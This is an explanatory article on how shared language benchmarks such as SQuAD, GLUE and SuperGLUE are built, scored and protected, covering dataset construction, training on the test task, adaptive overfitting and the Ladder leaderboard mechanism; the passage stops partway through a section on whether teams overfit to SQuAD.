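# How shared benchmarks such as SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE work, and why they speed up language research

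## The parts of a benchmark, with SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE as examples

In machine learning, a benchmark is a task or set of tasks, with standard data, a fixed scoring rule and a public ranking, that many research groups use to compare their systems. Three of the best known in language research are SQuAD (2016), which tests reading comprehension, and GLUE (2018) and its successor SuperGLUE (2019), which each combine several language tasks.

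### One question, from passage to score

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, opens with a short Wikipedia passage about the weather. The passage's first sentence defines precipitation as a product of condensed water vapor "that falls under gravity". A paid online worker read the passage, typed the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" and highlighted the word "gravity" as the answer. The passage, question and answer make up one example. The highlighted word is the example's label, the answer that counts as correct.

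A human reader finds the right clause and then has to see that "under" indicates a cause here, not a place. A computer system receives the passage and the question without the label, and must return a stretch of the passage. It gets no list of options, so any run of words in the passage is a possible answer.

Rajpurkar and colleagues built a fairly simple system and illustrated it with this question. The system considers only the grammatical phrases of the passage as candidates. It describes each candidate by many features, such as how many words it has, how rare those words are, and whether it is a noun phrase when the question begins with "what". Other features pair words in the question with words in or near the candidate. For "gravity", one feature links "fall" in the question to "gravity" itself, and another links "cause" to "under". Each feature has a weight learned in training. The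 system adds up the weights for each candidate and returns the one with the highest total.

Suppose that phrase is "gravity". A scoring program compares it with the label, ignoring punctuation and articles, and records an exact match. If the system had returned "under gravity", it would not have counted as an exact match, but a more lenient measure called F1 would have given partial credit for the shared word. The program scores every other test question the same way and averages the results. Exact match and F1 are metrics, which are formulas that turn a system's answers into a number. On the test questions, the Stanford system reached 40.4% exact match and 51.0% F1.

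The last part of a benchmark is the leaderboard, a public table that ranks the submitted systems. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) describes how outside teams upload their program to a Stanford platform, which runs it on questions they have never seen. The score then appears on the SQuAD leaderboard.

### Why the examples come in three sets

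The Stanford system learned from labelled examples, rather than from a hand-written rule, that "under gravity" can state a cause. During training, a program produces an answer, compares it with the label, and shifts its weights a little so that the correct answer would have scored higher. It repeats this with the next examples, and usually goes through the whole collection several times.

A system can do very well on its training examples and still be mediocre at the task. The Stanford system had 180 million features, enough to store a lot about particular questions. It scored 91.7% F1 on the questions it had trained on and 51.0% on new questions, and only the second score indicates how well it reads.

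Benchmark makers therefore divide their examples into three sets. Systems learn from the training set, their builders check progress on the development set, and the test set is for the final score. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues put 80% of the articles into the training set and 10% into each of the others. They divided by article, so no test question is about an article used for training.

A development set is needed alongside the training and test sets so that builders can try out settings without reusing the test set. *Dataset splitting*, a set of course notes from the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a researcher with 1,000 labelled items, 900 for training and 100 for testing. An existing method gets 68 of the test items right, and the researcher's new one gets 64. If the researcher keeps changing settings and testing on the same 100 items, some setting will probably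 get five more right by luck and appear to beat the existing method.

The danger is greater on a public benchmark, because hundreds of teams see scores from the same test set and adjust their systems in response. Researchers call the result adaptive overfitting, in which scores rise because teams have fitted their systems to one test set through repeated scoring, not because the systems have improved.

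### The four components, and what a score estimates

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of the practice, name four components of a benchmark:

1. a learning problem, which specifies what the system has to predict;
2. a standard dataset, split into a part for training and a part for evaluation;
3. a metric;
4. a public leaderboard.

Their example is MNIST, an older benchmark in which a system looks at a small image of a handwritten digit and names the digit. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, reports that the usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and that one of its creators, Yann LeCun, kept an informal leaderboard on his personal website. In February 1999, the error rates on it ranged from 12.0% for a plain linear classifier down to 0.7%. Current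 methods get about 99.87% of the images right. MNIST has reached saturation, meaning that top scores are too high for the benchmark to separate systems.

The word "standard" in the second component matters because scores from different test sets are hard to compare, even if each group collects its data by an agreed procedure, as happens in many sciences. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss an experiment in which four researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every system they tried did worse on the new images, by a margin equal to about five years of progress, but the order of the systems hardly changed. Two groups with separate test sets could not have told whether a gap between their scores came from the methods or from the images.

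Benchmark makers usually also publish scores for comparison. A baseline is the score of a simple or existing system. On SQuAD, random guessing scored 4.3% F1, a method that looked for overlapping words scored about 20%, and the feature-based system scored 51.0%. A human baseline is the score people get under a stated procedure, which SQuAD's makers put at 86.8%. It is below 100% partly because the workers who supplied the answers did not always agree, according to Stanford University's *Default Final Project Handout SQuAD Track*. Headroom is the gap between the best system's score and either the human baseline or the highest attainable score. SQuAD began with nearly 36 points of headroom.

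Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark score as an estimate of how well the system would do, on average, on an unlimited supply of new examples of the same kind. This interpretation is safe if the test examples are independent of the system, are drawn independently from the same source, and are numerous enough. Weaker conditions are sometimes sufficient. But no statistical condition of this kind justifies concluding that a system that answers questions on Wikipedia paragraphs also understands what it reads. That conclusion needs separate evidence.

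### SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

Four computer scientists at Stanford released SQuAD in 2016 because existing reading tests were either good but small, such as MCTest with its 2,640 questions, or large but partly artificial, made by blanking out words in existing text. SQuAD has a single task, and its first release had 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, added over 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not, so a system must also abstain when there is no answer. Stanford's website has a leaderboard for each version, and the best systems have long been above the human score on both.

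Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, in 2018. Most language systems of the time handled one task each. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wanted to reward systems that apply what they learn from one task to another, so they assembled nine tasks from existing datasets. These include deciding whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a line from a film review is favorable. Four of the nine involve natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (some of the tasks merge the last two options). The training sets range from 634 to 393,000 examples and total about 950,000. Some are deliberately small because a system that learns each task from scratch should do badly on them.

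Because GLUE has nine tasks, it needs some parts that SQuAD did without. One is an evaluation server. Teams run their systems on the test inputs and upload only the answers, which a program on the website scores. Another is an overall score, the unweighted average of the nine task scores, which determines a system's place on the leaderboard. The best baseline system from GLUE's makers scored 70.0 out of 100.

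It also has a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples, which experts wrote to test particular features of language and which do not count towards the ranking. One pair tests double negation. "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold. The best baseline scored 28 on this set, compared with 80 for six language researchers who labelled a sample, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

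Wang and colleagues checked the diagnostic examples for annotation artifacts, which are accidental patterns in the data that reveal the label without requiring the skill being tested. They tested two classifiers that had learned to predict the label from the second sentence alone. Without artifacts, such classifiers should do no better than chance. They got 32.7% and 36.4% of the examples right, close to what guessing among three labels would yield.

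SuperGLUE was created because systems outscored people on GLUE within about a year. By July 2019 the top system scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the 87.1 that other researchers had measured for people without special training. Much the same team that made GLUE, now including Facebook AI Research, then released a harder set of eight tasks. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept GLUE's overall design and its two most difficult tasks, and added formats such as answering questions about a paragraph and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The training sets total about 125,000 examples, with four fifths of them in one task and fewer than 600 in each of three others. The team's best baseline scored 71.5, and people scored 89.8.

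### Pretraining and fine-tuning

That baseline used pretraining followed by fine-tuning, an approach that became dominant in language research while GLUE was running. In pretraining, a model learns to predict words in an enormous amount of ordinary text, either the next word or one that has been hidden. This needs no human labelling, because the text itself contains the right answers. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the labelled examples of one task.

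For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues started from BERT, a pretrained model that Google had published in 2018. They made a separate copy for each task, put a small classifier on top, and trained each copy for at most ten passes over that task's examples. The average score was 69.0, against 44.3 for a system that represented a text as the average of its words. (An extra round of training on related data brought BERT to the 71.5 above.) In one task, which has 400 training examples, the system reads a sentence and picks the more plausible of two possible causes or effects. The word-averaging system got 51.6% right, where guessing would get about 50%, and BERT got 70.6%. Four hundred examples cannot teach a system much about the world, so most of that difference presumably came from what BERT had learned in pretraining.

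Today's large language models are often used without fine-tuning, since a user can describe the task in words. Moritz Hardt discusses the problem this creates for benchmarks in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The models train on huge collections of web text, and evaluators generally cannot tell what those collections contain. If they contain test questions or answers, which researchers call contamination, the score no longer shows how the model handles new material.

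### Does the arrangement speed up progress?

Scores on these benchmarks rose quickly. Within months of SQuAD's release, an outside team's neural network reached 70.3% F1, closing more than half the gap between the Stanford system and people. On one of GLUE's small inference tasks, accuracy rose from about 56%, near chance, to 86.3% in little more than a year. Did the benchmarks make methods develop faster, or did they only record progress that had other causes?

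Hardt firmly supports the first view. He regards competition on leaderboards as the main way machine learning has advanced, and finds this puzzling because statistical theory advised against using test sets so freely. Yet the SuperGLUE paper attributes the gains on GLUE to bigger models, more computing power, more data and better model designs. A leaderboard supplies none of these directly, so its rising scores could reflect progress it did not cause.

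A middle possibility is that a benchmark speeds up a field without prompting new ideas, by shortening the time a good idea goes unnoticed. The Netflix Prize illustrates this. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of its customers' film ratings. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that researchers had proposed matrix factorization, a technique that infers hidden traits of viewers and films from the ratings, for film recommendation by 1998, though many people credit the contest with its discovery. The contest's public leaderboard showed that the technique beat the usual methods, which had not been clear before.

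Shared benchmarks could also slow some ideas down. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, grant that shared tasks made progress comparable across laboratories, but argue that they penalize work whose value does not yet show up in the scores. Their example is neural networks. On the benchmarks of the late 1990s, a rival technique called the support vector machine looked stronger, so researchers turned to it, although neural networks later became the basis of nearly everything in the field. Any gain in speed has to be weighed against such losses, which are much harder to count.

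A rising curve on a leaderboard does little to show which of these accounts is right, since we would expect one under all of them. Better evidence would show what researchers did differently because a ranking existed, and how fast comparable work progressed without one.

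## Choosing the task and supplying the training data

Ranking systems by how well they "understand text" requires deciding what counts as understanding. Benchmark makers avoid defining it in general by choosing a narrower task that seems to require some understanding and has answers a program can check. In SQuAD, the task is to mark the words in a passage that answer a question. This leaves out much of what people do with a text, such as summarizing it or doubting it.

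### How SQuAD's makers collected the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues started from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a score based on the links pointing to a page. They picked 536 of these at random, removed images and tables, and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. The text was good quality and covered topics from musicians to abstract concepts. But it all came from an encyclopedia, so the training data contained no fiction and hardly any conversation.

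Dividing the data by article kept the test subjects new to every system, but it made the test questions less varied than their number suggests. The test set has only a tenth of the articles, so its thousands of questions cover about 54 articles.

The team hired question writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers had to live in the United States or Canada and to have completed at least 1,000 jobs, with 97% of their work accepted. They spent about four minutes on each paragraph, wrote up to five questions and highlighted the answers, for $9 an hour. At that pace, writing all the questions would cost roughly $14,000 in wages, which is cheap for a dataset forty times the size of MCTest. When the researchers checked 192 development questions by hand, they found 6.1% ambiguous, meaning they disagreed with the worker's answer or saw more than one possible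 answer.

A worker in a hurry can write a question by copying a sentence and replacing one word with "what", and a system can answer such a question by matching words. The team therefore disabled copy and paste, and a reminder above every paragraph asked workers to use their own words. All 192 checked questions differed from the passage in vocabulary or grammar, but only 13.6% required combining information from several sentences. Workers could also still see the paragraph as they wrote, and people tend to reuse wording they can see. The GLUE paper, which later reused SQuAD, noted that overlapping words are a reliable clue to the answer in the original task.

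SQuAD restricts answers to spans, meaning unbroken stretches of the passage, which makes them much easier to score than free-form answers. But this excludes questions whose answer is "no", an explanation, or anything else that the passage does not state word for word. Nearly a third of the answers are names, about a fifth are dates or other numbers, and only 3.7% are whole clauses.

For the development and test questions, the team paid for at least two additional answers each. These workers saw the question and the paragraph but not the original answer, and marked the shortest span that answered the question. The extra answers made scoring fairer to systems that chose a different but acceptable span, and they allowed an estimate of human performance. The additional workers also exposed some bad questions, as 2.6% of the development and test questions were marked unanswerable by at least one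 of them. The training questions had no such check, so a system learns from the first worker's answer alone.

### GLUE's nine existing tasks

Wang and colleagues took GLUE's training data from existing datasets. They reasoned that if researchers were already working on a dataset, they must consider it interesting and difficult. This saved the cost of collecting new data, and it meant that GLUE defined "general" language understanding by the tasks researchers already worked on. However, the team left out some tasks from SentEval, an earlier collection, because systems had nearly solved them.

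| Task | What the system decides | Source of the text | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | ten sources, including speech, fiction and government reports | 393,000 |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | the website Quora | 364,000 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | Wikipedia, by way of SQuAD | 105,000 |
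| SST-2 | whether a sentence is favorable | film reviews | 67,000 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | books and articles on linguistics | 8,500 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | mainly headlines and captions | 7,000 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | news | 3,700 |
| RTE | whether a sentence follows from another | news and Wikipedia | 2,500 |
| WNLI | whether a sentence still holds once a noun replaces its pronoun | fiction | 634 |

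GLUE's nine tasks count equally towards the overall score, so WNLI, with 634 training examples, weighs as much as MNLI, with 393,000. The imbalance is deliberate. It favors systems that can apply knowledge from the large tasks, or from other text, to the small ones.

The GLUE baselines suggest that the design worked as intended. GLUE's makers trained the same network both separately on each task and jointly on all of them. Joint training raised accuracy on RTE from 50.4% to 58.9% and on MRPC from 68.8% to 78.0%. It slightly lowered accuracy on the two largest tasks, from 76.9% to 74.1% on MNLI and from 86.5% to 84.3% on QQP. The average score still rose, from 66.5 to 70.0. If all nine training sets had been large, there would probably have been little reason to train on the tasks together.

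### SuperGLUE's open call

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. They had six criteria:

- The task should test whether a system can understand and reason about English text.
- It should be too hard for current systems, but most college-educated English speakers should be able to do it without specialist knowledge.
- A program must be able to score the answers in a way that matches human judgment.
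- Public training data must already exist.
- Inputs and outputs should be fairly simple, so that teams do not spend their time on designs that suit only one task.
- The license must allow researchers to use and redistribute the data.

The scoring criterion probably did the most to narrow what "understanding" could mean. It excluded some tasks in which a system writes text, because the automatic scores for such text were unreliable. Licensing problems, which have nothing to do with language, were among the main reasons for rejecting proposals. The makers also turned down many medical datasets, which researchers usually cannot get without special permission.

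The team tested both BERT, the pretrained model behind SuperGLUE's baselines, and paid human workers on the remaining candidate tasks. They dropped any task that people did poorly on without long training or that BERT did too well on. On PAWS, where the task is to decide whether two sentences with much the same words have the same meaning, BERT got 91.9% right and people 84%. On a task about spotting insincere questions, BERT scored 67.2 and people 66.7. People did better than BERT at judging whether a search query is a well-formed question, by 88.4% to 82.3%, but the team still considered the gap too small.

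SuperGLUE's makers acknowledge that the human scores used in this filter depended on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried, so a task could fail because its instructions were bad. The team also used the filter to select tasks on which BERT trailed people, so SuperGLUE's starting gap of about 18 points between people and the best baseline is weak evidence of how far machines were behind people in language generally.

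### Two faulty tasks

Reusing a dataset often means converting it to a new format, and this went wrong in two of GLUE's tasks. One was QNLI, which the team made from SQuAD by pairing each question with individual sentences from its passage. The task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. The team dropped pairs with few words in common so that a system could not succeed by counting shared words. But Wang and colleagues report that the first release could be treated as an easier task than they had intended, though they do not specify the easier task. They issued a corrected version, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

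WNLI has a simpler fault. The task comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which the reader has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Suppose a text says that Mark told Pete many lies about himself, then adds, "He should have been more truthful." WNLI replaces "he" with each name in turn, which produces a true example about Mark and a false one about Pete.

Often, one example of such a pair was in the training set and the other in the development set. A system that had memorized "this text goes with *true*" would then get the same text with the other name wrong, because the right answer was *false*. With only 634 training examples, memorizing was easy. In the GLUE paper, networks trained jointly on all tasks got between 9.9% and 32.4% of the development examples right, while random guessing would get about 50%.

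Here, models that memorized training examples scored so badly on the development set that builders could not use it to check their progress. On the test set, none of the makers' baselines beat always giving the more common answer, which scores 65.1%. Wang and colleagues reused the challenge in SuperGLUE but made sure that no sentence appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets.

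### Training data as an experimental control

A common training set saves each team the work of collecting its own. It also lets researchers compare methods by holding the data fixed. If two systems learn from the same examples and answer the same test questions, a difference between their scores must come from the method or from luck. An outside team's neural network soon beat Stanford's system on SQuAD. If that team had trained on its own questions, nobody could have known whether its method or its training data explained the higher score.

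Rankings obtained under this control seem to carry over well to other datasets. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt describes an experiment on image recognition. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset that matches the benchmark ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main systems of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the systems ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

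Language benchmarks never fully controlled the training data. Even GLUE's simplest baselines represented words with numbers that other researchers had computed from an enormous crawl of the web. SuperGLUE's rules let teams use almost any public or private data, with a few exceptions. For example, teams could not use the dictionary data that supplied the labels for WiC, a task about word senses. So by 2019 the benchmark fixed the examples for fine-tuning but left the choice of pretraining data open, and two systems could differ in their pretraining text as well as their design.

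Large language models removed most of what was left, because an evaluator who cannot see a model's training text cannot know how much its training prepared it for a given task. Hardt compares this to choosing the better of two students after an exam. The weaker student may score higher because of better preparation, so the person choosing has to adjust for preparation.

### Training on the test task

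*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tries to measure how much this preparation matters. It defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. This differs from contamination because the model need not have seen any test questions. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text, or try several mixtures of text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores.

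Developers can deliberately select pretraining data that resembles a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to predict these scores for the entire collection. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, so selecting them is very different from copying the test.

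Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 models that had gone through pretraining only, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because from about then developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. To compare newer and older models fairly, they fitted this equation:

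A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is the amount of computation used in pretraining. Below the threshold c, accuracy stays at the chance score r. Above it, accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of C, at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random noise. The quantity of interest is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation.

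Newer models scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each task, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. Afterwards the gap was half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, as we would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

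A lead could also vanish because fine-tuning favors older models, so the team tested a lead whose cause they knew. Using only older models, they fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much like the lead of real newer models. When the team then fine-tuned both the originals and the copies, the difference fell to 0.6 points on both benchmarks.

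Another experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models lead because they memorized test questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators normally calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In this format, newer and older models differed by about a point at most. When the researchers listed the options for the same questions, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. If the newer models had memorized the questions, they should have had some lead in the usual format too. They seem mostly to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

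Models could still improve despite these results, because the equation compares them at equal computation and developers kept using more of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also note that Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, an older model almost nine times its size. The two models took similar amounts of computation to train, but Llama 3 8B takes far less to run.

### Fine-tuning every model before the test

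"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" proposes giving every model the same fine-tuning before testing it. The paper compares this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up as well.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, seven of them GLUE tasks, to see whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in a similar order. It measured similarity with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Without fine-tuning, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time. With fine-tuning, the average was 0.76,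 or agreement about 88% of the time. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

This is good evidence that unequal preparation had been distorting the rankings, although the choice of benchmarks may make the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. The adjusted ranking indicates which model would be best after further training, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt one. Zhang and colleagues accept that the ordinary score is more useful to somebody who wants to use a model as it comes.

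*Leaderboard Incentives* also makes a theoretical argument for the repair. It models a benchmark as a game in which the designer sets the rules and developers then decide how much effort to put into raising their scores. Under current rules the game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own plan. Each developer always has a reason to respond to the others with more preparation for the test. If the designer tunes every model before testing it, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models' ranking matches their underlying quality.

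The practical obstacle is finding the data. Zhang and colleagues could use only benchmarks that come with at least 1,000 training examples, and many important benchmarks have none. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems are often used to test language models. Evaluators have to find training data for it elsewhere, and the choice matters. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16 points depending on the collection, which is more than enough to change the order of models in a ranking.

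Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one labelled example. They first train the model on that example to teach it the format. The model then answers each test question repeatedly, without seeing the labels, and the training rewards answers that match the majority of its attempts. This breaks the old rule against training on test material, so they checked the method by training on half the questions and testing on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

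They also used the method to compare a mathematics model with versions that other teams had trained further to improve its reasoning. Those versions had led by 27 points on average, but nearly all of that lead disappeared with the method. One exception, a model trained on the outputs of a much stronger one, kept its lead.

### What recent benchmarks supply instead

When a benchmark has no training set, evaluators often give the model a few solved examples with each question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave five for MMLU and GSM8K, ten for HellaSwag and 25 for ARC, following a popular leaderboard. The examples show the model what an answer should look like, but they are far too few to even out differences in models' earlier training.

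Developers now largely assemble their own training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compiled 1,535 tasks to train agents that work by typing commands into a computer. It compared each task's instructions with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. SQuAD's makers had kept training and test material apart for everyone by dividing the articles once, in 2016. Each developer now has to check its own training data for overlap with every benchmark on which it wants to report a score.

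## Hidden test data and repeated submissions

SQuAD's makers published the training and development questions with their answers, but they have never released the test set. If its answers were public, a team could store them and get a perfect score without reading the passages. Secrecy prevents this but not adaptive overfitting, which happens when a team keeps adjusting its system in response to scores on the same test. *Datasets* quotes a 1973 textbook that warned against this as "training on the testing data".

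A more recent textbook recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. A public benchmark cannot do this because it exists to score many systems over several years. Popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. How many evaluations can a hidden test set support before its scores become misleading?

### How far luck can move a score

In the holdout method, researchers test a system on examples kept out of its training. A system that would get 80% of an unlimited supply of questions right will probably get close to 8,000 right on a test of 10,000, though the exact number depends on which questions the test's makers happened to draw. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how large the difference is likely to be. It assumes that the makers drew the questions independently from one source and that the builders finished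 the system without using them.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the version for k systems, all fixed before anyone sees a score. The probability that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k · exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of test items. The factor k appears because the chance that at least one score is badly off cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual scores. If we accept a risk of δ, we can set the expression equal to δ and solve for ε:

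ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 test items and a 5% risk of error, the margin for a single system is √(ln(2/0.05)/20,000), or about 0.0136, so its score is probably within 1.4 percentage points of the true value. The margin is 2.3 points for a thousand systems and 3.0 for a million. It grows very slowly because the number of systems is inside a logarithm, so one test set could serve a whole field for decades if teams never reacted to their scores.

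The formula works for any metric that gives each item a score between 0 and 1, so it covers both exact match and F1. But SQuAD does not quite satisfy the assumption of independent questions. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, count 9,533 questions in the test set, from only 46 articles, so the real margin is presumably wider than the formula suggests. (The margin for the difference between two systems is a separate matter, since both answer the same questions.)

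### Why reacting to scores breaks the guarantee

The formula no longer applies once a team changes its system because of a test score. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that the system then depends on the test data.

Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. Imagine a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. A team does the following:

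1. It submits 1,000 lists of answers, each produced by flipping coins.
2. It keeps the lists that scored above 50%, which will be about half of them.
3. For each question, it takes the majority answer among the lists it kept, and submits the result.

The kept lists beat 50% by luck, by about 0.4 points on average. The vote combines hundreds of these small advantages, so the final list should score about 57%. On new questions it would get 50%, like any other list of coin flips. The extra seven points come entirely from what the team learned about the test answers from its scores. For systems fixed in advance, the margin was 2.3 points.

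In this attack the false gain grows like √(k/n), so four times as many submissions roughly double it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, proves that no strategy can produce a much larger false gain. In the proof, a team decides beforehand how it will react to every possible score. Its first system can get anything from 0 to n questions right, so there are n + 1 possible scores, and each may lead to a different second system. Each of those systems also has n + 1 possible scores, so after k rounds the plan contains at most (n + 1)^k systems.

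The team could have written down this whole plan before anyone drew the test questions, so all the systems in it are fixed in advance. The earlier formula therefore applies if we replace k with (n + 1)^k, and the resulting margin grows like √(k · ln(n + 1)/n). With 1,000 rounds and 10,000 questions, the margin is 68 points, which is useless as a guarantee. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that adapting to the test data can greatly increase the number of test examples needed for a reliable score, though it does not always invalidate the score.

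### The Ladder

The coin-flipping attack works because the leaderboard returns an exact score every time, including differences due only to luck. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, a way of running a leaderboard, to withhold those differences. Their paper describes it in terms of error rates, but it is easier to follow with accuracy:

1. The organizer chooses a margin, for example one percentage point.
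2. A team submits a system, and the organizer computes its accuracy on the hidden labels without showing it to the team.
3. If the accuracy exceeds the team's previous best by more than the margin, the organizer publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. This becomes the new best.
4. Otherwise, the organizer shows the previous best again.

Suppose a team's best published score is 80%. If a new submission gets 80.7% right, the leaderboard still shows 80%, so the team learns only that it has not clearly improved. If the submission gets 81.6% right, the leaderboard shows 82%.

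A team can pass the one-point margin at most about a hundred times, however often it submits. Most submissions now get the same answer, so they share a single branch in the textbook's branching plan, and the plan contains far fewer systems. Blum and Hardt prove that the published best score is off by at most a constant times (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). The organizer gives up accurate scores for the other submissions, but a leaderboard does not need those scores.

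This guarantee is weak for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 test items. The expression comes to about 12 points even without the constant, which is more than the coin-flipping attack gains. Its advantage is that it grows slowly with the number of submissions, reaching only about 13 points at a million.

In a simulation, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt ran the attack against an ordinary leaderboard and a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, both with 4,000 hidden labels. This version required a submission to beat the previous best by about one standard error, a measure of how much the difference between two scores varies by chance. The ordinary leaderboard's score soon rose far above its true value. The Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from chance alone, even though the researchers had adapted the attack to work better against it.

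They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but it does not show that the Ladder was necessary, since little overfitting had occurred in that contest.

A team could get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 follow-up, calculates that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts per participant. Hardt describes a related method, the reusable holdout, which answers questions about the test data through an algorithm that no single example can influence much. The number of times analysts can safely use the data then grows roughly with the square of its size.

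### How the three benchmarks protect their test sets

SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE all report ordinary scores. They rely on keeping test data hidden, and GLUE and SuperGLUE also limit how often a team may submit.

SQuAD keeps its test data the most secret. Every team has to upload its program and never sees the test questions, as Miller and colleagues confirm. This makes more work for teams, whose programs must run on someone else's computers, but it also leaves the organizers with a collection of working systems that researchers can later run on new questions.

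On GLUE, teams upload only their answers, at most twice a day. This is easier for everyone than uploading the model, especially a large one. But teams can read the test sentences, so a dishonest team could label them by hand. Even an honest team might notice patterns in them and design its system accordingly.

SuperGLUE also requires only answers, but it limits each team to two submissions a day and six a month. A team can therefore get at most 72 scores a year, compared with 730 under the daily limit alone. The monthly limit reduces what each team can learn about the test set, but the field as a whole learns more than any one team, because a hundred teams could still collect 7,200 scores a year and they read about each other's successes.

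SuperGLUE's rules also forbid systems from sharing information across test examples. On GLUE's pronoun task, WNLI, a system that compared two versions of the same text could infer that only one is true, without working out what the pronoun refers to. The organizers see only the uploaded answers, so they rely on teams to follow this rule.

Competitions with a closing date can also save a second hidden test set for the final ranking. The Netflix Prize held back about three million film ratings, using half for the running leaderboard and the other half to determine the winner. Kaggle does much the same, with a public score during the contest and a private one at the end. A benchmark that stays open for years has no obvious moment to use its second test set, and once it publishes those scores, teams can start adapting to that set too.

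### Did teams overfit to SQuAD?

By 2020, teams had been competing on SQuAD for almost four years. Miller and colleagues tested whether their scores had become inflated by writing new questions and running the old systems on them. They divided the change in a system's score into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old score overstates how well the system does on new questions of the same kind. The distribution gap is the change in score from moving to a different kind of question or text. Sampling error is the change due to chance in which new questions were drawn, here about 0.6 F1 points in either direction.

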